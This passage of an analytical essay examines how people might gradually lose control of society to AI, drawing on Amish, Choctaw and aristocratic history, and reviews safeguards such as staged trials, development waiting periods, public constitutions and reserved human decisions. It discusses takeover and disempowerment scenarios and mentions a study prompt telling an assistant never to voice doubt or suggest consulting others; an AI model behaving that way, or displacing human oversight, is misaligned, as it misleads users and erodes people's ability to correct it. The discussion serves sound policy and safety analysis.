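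| The community keeps land and income | Amish farms | Land probably, wages less certainly | Only if AI respects ownership |

The Amish are about one in 800 Americans, so the country gives up very little by letting them live differently. Humanity as a whole would be asking for much more, mainly in land. If machines made the economy 1,000 times bigger, giving everyone today's average income would take only 0.1% of it, but people would still need somewhere to live and grow food. Farming already uses nearly half of the world's habitable land, and that share wouldn't shrink just because machines produced more of everything else.

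Duvenaud worries about this later stage, when land or energy has become scarce again. He imagines ten or a hundred people living comfortably on an acre of land, whom the rest of society comes to see as "criminally decadent". The same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual minds that others find more deserving. This scenario requires a very large machine economy and a big change in moral opinion, so it may never happen. But it does identify a weakness in relying on tolerance, because a community's resources can become more valuable to others long after everyone has got used to tolerating it.

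Courts should remain useful for as long as people control governments, and AI might help by giving small communities cheap legal advice. But the Amish won their school exemption from Supreme Court judges who admired them and could expect officials to obey the ruling. The Cherokee won in the same court in 1832, but Georgia ignored the ruling and they lost their land.

Speed is a more immediate problem. The Amish in Lancaster County had about ten years to observe the telephone. Bill Gates expects AI to affect almost every kind of work over a 20-year transition, during which a district that reviews its Ordnung twice a year would hold 40 council meetings. In September 2026, Gates said that "most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving", according to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*. New AI assistants from big companies now seem to arrive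 almost daily, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

A community can refuse all AI until it knows more about it. The Amish have done without their own cars for a century, so they could presumably do without chatbots for 20 years. But they can't delay AI's effects on the market they sell to. An Amish furniture workshop could lose its orders to automated factories before its church had discussed robots.

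Advice is also harder to judge when the adviser knows much more than the person asking. A farmer who doubted a salesman's claims for a new plough could wait and look at his neighbour's harvest. Many questions people ask AI can't be tested this way. An essay in The New Atlantis describes a chatbot that talked to a parent whose son hated taking Ritalin, a drug for attention problems. The chatbot suggested talking to the boy's doctor and asking the boy what a good school day would look like. The essay gives another answer a person might have offered, which was to take him out of the school, and says OpenAI probably wouldn't let ChatGPT offer such advice. This could be bad advice, but the parent never got to consider it. Asking several chatbots would help less if their developers all avoided the same controversial answers.

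Land is probably the most durable protection, since a farm still produces food when wages fall. But American landowners pay property tax in dollars. An Amish farmer who owed $5,000 a year and had no paying customers could lose the farm without anyone breaking the law, much as the Choctaw lost land to debts they couldn't repay by hunting.

### How control could slip away without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Duvenaud is one of the co-authors. Their argument for gradual disempowerment goes roughly as follows:

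1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need workers, soldiers, officials and artists, who can refuse to cooperate.
3. As AI replaces people in these roles, a refusal matters less. People may also find it harder to use their votes and purchases to get what they want.
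4. Some existing incentives already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a culture shaped by AI may make it harder for citizens to organise.
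6. Eventually people may be unable to command the resources they need, perhaps even to stay alive.

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, competition would still create pressure to replace people, because a company or army that keeps people in jobs machines do better may lose to one that doesn't. A prime minister could want to slow automation and still decide that doing it alone would put her country at too great a disadvantage.

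The second step is the most important and the easiest to test against history. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slavery is a strong counterexample, since plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers and treated them brutally. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work, and owners used violence to stop enslaved people from doing so. Legal freedom therefore explains part of the good treatment that Duvenaud attributes to economic need. It wouldn't protect people in his scenario, however, because a legal right to strike gives little leverage to someone whose work nobody needs.

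Oil provides better evidence about governments that don't depend on their citizens for money. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic, and suggested that this was partly because they could do without much taxation. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that more resource income didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one.

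A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still listen to them, particularly if it did so before the oil money arrived. This is evidence against treating disempowerment as inevitable. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, drive buses and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a state that could replace all of them, and no oil exporter has come close to that.

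Duvenaud also thinks unemployed citizens could frighten their governments. Democracies can tolerate disruptive protest partly because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of adults had nothing but free time, he expects governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their political power after becoming unusually effective activists. Both claims can be true, but the argument holds only if governments have obedient police or machines when the protests begin.

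Duvenaud's point about a basic income applies more directly to communities with unusual values. If everyone lives on a fixed pool of government payments, more for one group means less for another. Officials may then have to decide which ways of life deserve support. He concedes that everyone could join together to demand a bigger pool.

An Amish district doesn't currently need the state to approve of how its members spend their earnings, but it might need that approval if they lived on state payments. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel already experience a version of this, because other Israelis regularly argue about whether the state should pay for their religious study.

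Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. He said it would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing, competing machines was good in itself. The 70% to 80% estimate covers sudden AI takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment.

### Aristocrats who stayed rich

Losing power doesn't always make people worse off. In 1800 British aristocrats owned much of the country and dominated Parliament. By 1914 industrialists had overtaken many of them, and the House of Lords had lost its veto over most laws. But an earl now had trains, anaesthetics and a telephone. Some aristocrats got richer because they owned coal or city land, and millions of other people gained far more. People who are relaxed about AI expect something similar. Humans might control a shrinking share of the world and still live better every decade.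 If AIs can have lives that matter, their gains would count too.

Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the same aristocrats. They had land and political connections and could see industry coming, yet they mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, though he doesn't claim to be a historian. Outcomes varied by family. Cheap American grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, and many landowners sold estates after the First World War. But the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest families in Britain.

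The aristocrats' experience shows that a group can lose its dominance peacefully. But they had about a century to adjust, and they could join the new economy by sitting on company boards or marrying into industrial families. The people who overtook them also wanted secure property, so the same courts kept protecting both groups.

Handloom weavers had less to fall back on. Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* (1962) reports that their average weekly wage in Bolton fell from 33 shillings in 1795 to about five and a half by the early 1830s. They were still free to weave and sell cloth, but power looms had made it cheap. Their grandchildren could find other work in a growing economy, but that may not be possible if machines can do nearly all work.

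### When work still pays, but not enough to live on

Economists have a good reason to doubt that human work will ever become worthless. David Ricardo explained in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, and the same holds for a person and a machine.

A person can still gain by trading with a machine that is better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade at five reports a meal, the person can cook for an hour and get ten reports instead of writing one, and the machine's owner gets each meal for five reports instead of ten.

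Ricardo's argument says that both sides do better than they would without the trade. It doesn't say that either will earn enough to live on. If buyers don't care who does a job, they won't pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work:

w ≤ a × c

Here *w* is the person's hourly wage, *c* is the cost of using a machine for an hour, and *a* is the machine hours needed to match one hour of the person's work in the job that suits her best. If a machine can do that hour's work in six minutes, *a* is 0.1. The table uses *a* = 0.1 and a 40-hour week.

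| Situation | Machine cost per hour | Highest hourly wage | Highest weekly wage | Weekly cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are scarce | $1,000 | $100 | $4,000 | $300 |
| Machines are cheaper | $100 | $10 | $400 | $300 |
| Machines are very cheap | $5 | $0.50 | $20 | $300 |
| Machines compete for land and energy | $100 | $10 | $400 | $600 |

In every row, the wage is above zero and the worker gains from trading, but in the last two rows she can't live on what she earns.

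Very cheap machines would also make many purchases cheaper, so the third row probably overstates the cost of living. But land and energy might not get cheaper. If they made up $60 of the worker's $300, her $20 wouldn't cover her costs even if everything else were free.

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that the first row is a realistic possibility. He reasoned that computing power will always be limited, so if it has extremely valuable uses, nobody will waste it on jobs that people can do. This is correct while chips remain scarce relative to demand. But high prices give companies a strong reason to make more chips, and Smith himself worried that AI might compete with people for energy.

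Horses had a comparative advantage too. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and around 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but for most owners the work no longer covered the cost of feeding and stabling it.

People differ from horses in ways that could keep their wages up. The limit in the formula applies only when buyers would accept a machine's work, and some buyers will pay extra for a human priest or a handmade Amish table. People can also own land and trade with one another. If machines refused to trade, people who still had their farms, mines and power stations could go on producing for themselves much as they do now. So the comparative advantage argument gives reason to expect a decent living mainly for people who have kept enough resources to manage without trading with machines.

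### Whether property law would bind AI

Most retired people live safely on pensions and investments instead of wages. They couldn't physically defend their savings against everyone else, but the law protects those savings. Future humans could similarly live on shares in AI companies. AIs might respect those shares because they would need reliable contracts among themselves, and allowing theft from humans would make those contracts less secure.

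Even perfect respect for property wouldn't necessarily keep people in control. For example, people might own 99% of the world's capital, while AI-run firms with no human owners have the other 1%. People earn 5% a year but spend some of it, so their wealth grows by 3%. The firms earn 10% and reinvest it all. The firms catch up after about 70 years, when people are nearly eight times as rich as they were at the start. After a century, people own only about 12% of the capital. Because people grow richer even as their share shrinks, this example supports the comparison with the aristocrats. It assumes that the law allows firms without human owners, which legislators could refuse to permit.

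The greater danger is that the stronger side stops respecting the law. American settlers had well-developed property law and mostly respected one another's land titles, but their government took land from the Kiowa and Comanche in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court allowed it. A society's need for secure contracts among its own members therefore doesn't guarantee that it will protect outsiders. Retired people are much safer, because judges and voters have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

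It is hard to predict whether humans would be insiders or outsiders in a machine economy. AI built to work within human law might treat human property like any other property. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small income from ownership, and that it might be very cheap to keep them alive. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument, and the most hopeful answers depend on that part.

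### Whether developers can train AI to respect a community

AI developers can shape how a system treats people before it meets any of them. They could train it to respect a community's rules, warn members who rely on it too much, and leave when asked. No past community had a stronger neighbour that its own allies could design. The Choctaw, for example, had no part in forming Thomas Jefferson's character. This difference is probably the best reason to think that communities will fare better with advanced AI than history suggests.

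But a company would do most of the designing, and it would need to decide whose values to use. The New Atlantis describes how the Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, tried to collect values from about 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each person how ChatGPT should answer a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then asked about the person's reasons until it could write a short "card" describing a value, such as religious adherence. Participants voted on which value mattered more in a given situation, and the researchers recorded the winner as the "wiser" value for that situation.

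The institute reported that 89% of participants thought the process had represented their value fairly, even if that value hadn't won. That is impressive for such divisive questions, but the process would protect the Amish poorly, because they would lose almost any national vote about how to live. They would need an AI that followed a district's rules inside the district, whatever most Americans preferred.

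Training might also fail. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose some control gradually, and then a badly aligned AI will take the rest. Even if training succeeds, the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe remains. An AI that faithfully serves a furniture company will help it undercut Amish workshops, even if it has no hostility to the Amish.

People who study AI safety disagree about how much this matters. One contributor to the online discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* called current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient". Another disagreed, citing corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. A corrigible AI would let a community change course, but the community would first have to notice the problem and agree on what it wanted.

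### How AI affects its users' judgement now

Anthropic has examined whether real conversations with its Claude models could weaken users' judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for distortion of users' beliefs about reality, their value judgements and their actions. It defines reality distortion as an AI making it harder for someone to see the world accurately by confirming things like factual errors, conspiracy theories, medical misinformation or paranoid beliefs. Under a grading prompt, the grade depends on whether the assistant's reply supports or resists the distortion, so two conversations that start from the same false belief could get different grades.

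The appendix includes instructions for an assistant to be warm, never express uncertainty and avoid suggesting that people consult anyone else. An assistant that followed them would be a bad adviser for an Amish church member, because if it settled each of her doubts in private, her relatives and ministers might never learn that she had any.

Developers can change that kind of behaviour fairly easily by training an assistant to admit doubt and suggest talking to someone, but users may prefer the more confident version. A community could also notice an effect even if only a small share of conversations went badly. To illustrate the scale with a made-up rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day and distorted one in 10,000 would distort 10,000 a day.

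Grading conversations is a good way to find harmful replies, but it can't show what people did next. A man might get bad advice that his wife tells him to ignore. A woman might get excellent advice every day for five years and gradually stop asking her rabbi anything. She may have changed more than he did, although a grader would find nothing wrong with any of her conversations. Some ultra-Orthodox Americans already ask AI about Jewish law, so this is a practical issue for their rabbis.

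To detect value drift, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare them with similar people who used AI less. They could ask each person whom they consult before a big decision and whether they would still accept a community ruling they disliked.

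## Institutions that could protect human self-government alongside AI

A study that followed AI users for several years would finish after most of them had settled into their habits. Governments and towns have to decide sooner, so they need ways to limit the damage from a bad decision and to reverse it. Some of these are already law and others are proposals. Their supporters rarely mention the Amish or Iceland, but most of the methods resemble something an earlier community did.

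| Method | Who enforces it now | Closest earlier mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Staged trial | A state regulator | Amish districts watching the first few users |
| Wait before AI helps build its successor | The company itself | Bhutan's delay of television |
| Public input on model behaviour | The company itself | Iceland's right to comment on European rules |
| AI representative | Whoever runs it | Amish go-betweens |
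| Human alternative and right to switch | Courts and regulators | Singapore's extra water sources |
| Decisions reserved for people | Legislatures and courts | The Amish refusal to own cars |

### Trials that loosen in stages

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

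Utah does this through a temporary exception to its licensing rules. The state's AI office can't grant one without the agency that regulates the field, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The exception for Nolla lasts 12 months. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state doesn't endorse the product, and patients who are physically harmed keep any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

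An Amish district also lets a few people use a tool while others watch, but it doesn't set in advance how many cases must go well. Utah's numbers are an improvement, but they are small. If nothing serious goes wrong in *n* cases, the true rate of serious problems could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those rates may be acceptable for acne cream but wouldn't be for heart drugs.

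An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and six months later the state started the acne pilot. The AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it has some reason to see its own trials as successes. An outside body with the power to stop a trial would help.

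A year is also too short to reveal slow effects. It should be long enough to expose bad prescriptions, but not to show whether young doctors who see fewer skin complaints become worse at recognising them.

### Waiting before AI builds its successor

AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't mean equally faster progress, but in November 2026 the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If each model builds a better one more quickly, people may have no time to check any of them.

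Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law to slow AI development. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and put outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

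No law requires the wait yet. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said it might get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Terry reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Stanton thinks a law could become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

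The waiting period might be less effective than it seems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a recent model of how AI progress could accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued for gaining an extra year or two. In this model of AI progress, each day of a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days, so at that rate gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because longer waits seem to gain less per day. Each day of the 14-day wait gained 2.6 days.

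These figures depend on one model of something that has never happened. A company could also weaken the rule by calling a much better system an update, so the law would need a test for what counts as new. The delay also helps only if people use the time, which Bhutan mostly failed to do when it delayed television. A delay with on-site evaluators is more promising, but it would give them time to examine the AI model rather than give a town time to see how its residents use it.

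In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead propose limits on capability. Laboratories would agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. They would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible place to start. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

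### Asking the public how a model should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the principles for a language model. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution". About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

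The software sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, then looks for statements that every group supports. Suppose 80% of voters are in group A and 20% in group B:

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Simple vote | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

The first statement wins a simple vote, but the second does better across groups. A minority can therefore hold back a principle it dislikes, as long as the software identifies the minority as a group.

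The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it, then trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison. About half of the content of the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

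The experiment showed that a company can train a usable model on principles it didn't write. But the method would do little for a very small community, because the software sorted participants into only two groups, and a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include about one Amish person, who probably wouldn't be online to take part.

Later exercises have left the final decision with the company. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their views with its published rules. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some of the suggested changes and declined others. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. Its staff wrote most of it, with comments from outside experts and no public vote.

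This is closer to Iceland's say over European rules than to an Amish council meeting, where the members decide.

A community can get somewhat more control by writing its own instructions for a model it rents. A school could tell a tutoring system never to solve a problem before the child has tried it. But the provider's rules take priority, and an update may change how the model follows the school's instruction. The school would need to run a set of test questions after every update, and be able to return to the old version or leave the provider if the answers got worse.

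### An AI that bargains for the community

A small community often loses in negotiations because it can't afford enough experts. An AI representative could read a 200-page contract overnight, find a clause that lets the price triple, and compare the terms with what other towns got. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, 2025) argues that users should control the agents that act for them, because agents controlled by large platforms would serve the platforms. It calls for public computing power and open models to make this possible.

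But the representative is itself an outside system. If the town rents it from the company it is bargaining with, or from one of that company's partners, the town can't easily tell whether the advice serves its interests. The Choctaw had a similar problem at Mount Dexter, where the interpreter also received money under the treaty. He may have translated faithfully, but people who spoke no English had no way to check.

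A lawyer who secretly worked for the other side could lose their licence. AI suppliers generally don't owe their customers that kind of loyalty, and a legislature could change this by making them liable for undisclosed conflicts of interest. Until then, a town could run an open model on its own computer, or ask systems from two unrelated suppliers to criticise each other's advice. Neither method would catch a fault that all the models share.

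A model the town controls may also be a weaker negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain over consumer goods. Agents built on stronger models generally got better deals, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. This matters little for small contracts. If a local model gets terms 5% worse on a €25,000 contract, the town loses €1,250 a year, which is a fair price for knowing that the model serves the town's interests. In a negotiation over land or water, a model that is weak or serves another party's interests could do lasting harm, so people should approve every concession themselves.

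### Rights to a person and to another provider

Some rights to avoid or leave an automated system are already in force. Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Even where an exception applies, people can usually ask for a human to review the decision. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That reasoning makes it harder for an office to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends.

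Other laws protect people who don't want to use digital services at all. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva backed a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. Israel's law on voice messages for kosher phones has a similar purpose but imposes a much more specific duty. Israel's approach is probably more useful, because a person who missed a deadline can point out that they never received the required message.

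The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers of cloud services switch providers. The provider can't demand more than two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for switching. A town that rents AI as a cloud service could use the Act to get its records back, but it couldn't make another company's model reach the same decisions.

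A right to have a human do a job is worth little if no human can still do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined the work of doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of cases before the centres introduced AI and 22% a few months afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so AI may not explain the whole drop, but it happened quickly and to experienced doctors. To keep a skill, people have to use it regularly, which costs money even in years when the AI works well.

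### Which decisions people should keep

In November 2026 the leaders of the main American AI companies argued in public about whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, just as people should prefer self-driving cars once the statistics show they are safer.

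Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as writing that having AI govern society is "a terrible idea". He is more open to AI doing specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but would consider limits where AI builds other AI or threatens many jobs. Williams doesn't believe the denial and cites Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

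Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a handover to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than they sound, and their stated positions do look alike. They all sell systems that automate more and more work and say that people should stay in control.

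Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry accept control by AI without wanting it. He told a Harvard audience that they share "the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Others do want it, but only under certain conditions. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent.

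The comparison with cars supports a weaker conclusion than its defenders want. Everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and anyone can count crashes, but people disagree about what a fair distribution of housing or school places would be, so no track record could show that an AI had got it right. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well in extreme cases but doesn't settle many of the cases in between. For example, an engineer might think of deciding a housing claim as a task, but it is also an act of government toward the family whose claim is refused.

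A workable rule reserving decisions for humans would therefore have to name those decisions. In her Front Porch Republic essay, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane argues that AI products appear too quickly for anyone to judge them one at a time. She points to the Amish, who refused car ownership as a category and so had time to work out the exceptions. She suggests that schools likewise decide first whether AI belongs in education at all, then discuss exceptions. A legislature could do the same for decisions such as criminal sentences or child custody, and courts could overturn decisions that broke the rule. But a judge who always agreed with the AI would obey the rule while giving up the decision, and people outside the courtroom could not easily tell.

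### A town considers automating its benefits office

Suppose a town of 5,000 people in the European Union decides 1,200 claims a year for housing help and emergency payments. Each claim takes a caseworker three hours, and a caseworker has 1,600 hours a year for claims. The town therefore needs 2.25 caseworkers, who cost €135,000 a year at €60,000 each. A company offers an AI system that would do the work for €25,000.

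The council should first choose which decisions to reserve for people. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud. A state review later found that 93% of roughly 22,000 accusations made without human involvement were wrong. The town could therefore let the AI approve claims but require a person to decide on every refusal, benefit cut or fraud accusation. The council would also keep the power to change who qualifies.

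The town could then run a staged trial, as Utah does. Caseworkers might approve every decision on the first 200 claims, check the next 400 afterwards, and check a sample of the rest. Residents could decide at a public meeting how to treat awkward cases, such as a student who lives with his grandparents, and turn those cases into test questions for every update. Before signing the contract, the town could have another supplier's AI examine it and a lawyer read the parts on price, data and cancellation.

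After the trial, the town should keep one caseworker. If 30% of claims look likely to fail, reviewing them takes 1,080 hours a year. Deciding a random tenth of all claims without seeing the AI's answer takes another 360. Together, these tasks are nearly a full-time job, and they keep the caseworker practiced at deciding claims. The office would then cost €85,000 a year, saving €50,000 instead of the €110,000 that full automation would save. The difference is €12 per resident.

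The random tenth is also a check on the AI. If the system gets one claim in 50 wrong, the caseworker has a 91% chance of coming across at least one error in a year's 120 claims (1 − 0.98¹²⁰). If it gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, the chance is only 11%. Twenty towns using the same system would raise that to 91% by sharing their results, so small towns have good reason to cooperate.

Indiana's experience suggests that reversing automation can be slow and expensive. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate much of its welfare system, moving many routine decisions from local caseworkers to call centres and websites. After many complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals, it cancelled the contract in 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. The lawsuits lasted about a decade. The courts held that IBM owed Indiana $128 million in damages and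 that Indiana owed IBM about $50 million, largely for taking over IBM's subcontractors. A town of 5,000 couldn't afford such a dispute, so it would have to prepare for a reversal from the start.

| Needed to reverse in year five | What to do from year one |
|---|---|
| People who can decide claims | Keep the caseworker, and train a deputy or share one with a nearby town |
| Usable records | Store every claim, decision and reason on the town's own computers in a common format |
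| Known rules | Keep a written rulebook, so that the real rules don't exist only in the AI's settings |
| A legal way out | Agree a yearly right to cancel, with no penalty |
| Money | Save about €50,000 |
| A real choice | End the system after five years unless the council votes to renew it |

The €50,000, equal to one year's savings, would pay for another 1.25 caseworkers during six months of training (€37,500) and for running the AI during that time (€12,500). The automatic end date copies Utah's 12-month limit. It matters because a council that has to act to stop a system will usually delay doing so.

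The plan could still fail if the AI is popular. People who get an answer in five minutes will apply more often, and the council may add new benefits because they cost so little to run. If claims double to 2,400 a year, deciding them by hand would take 4.5 caseworkers and €270,000 a year, twice what the office cost before. The town would still have the legal right to return to deciding claims by hand, but it probably couldn't afford to. It should check every year how many claims it could handle without the AI, and either add to its savings or limit growth while the shortfall is still small.
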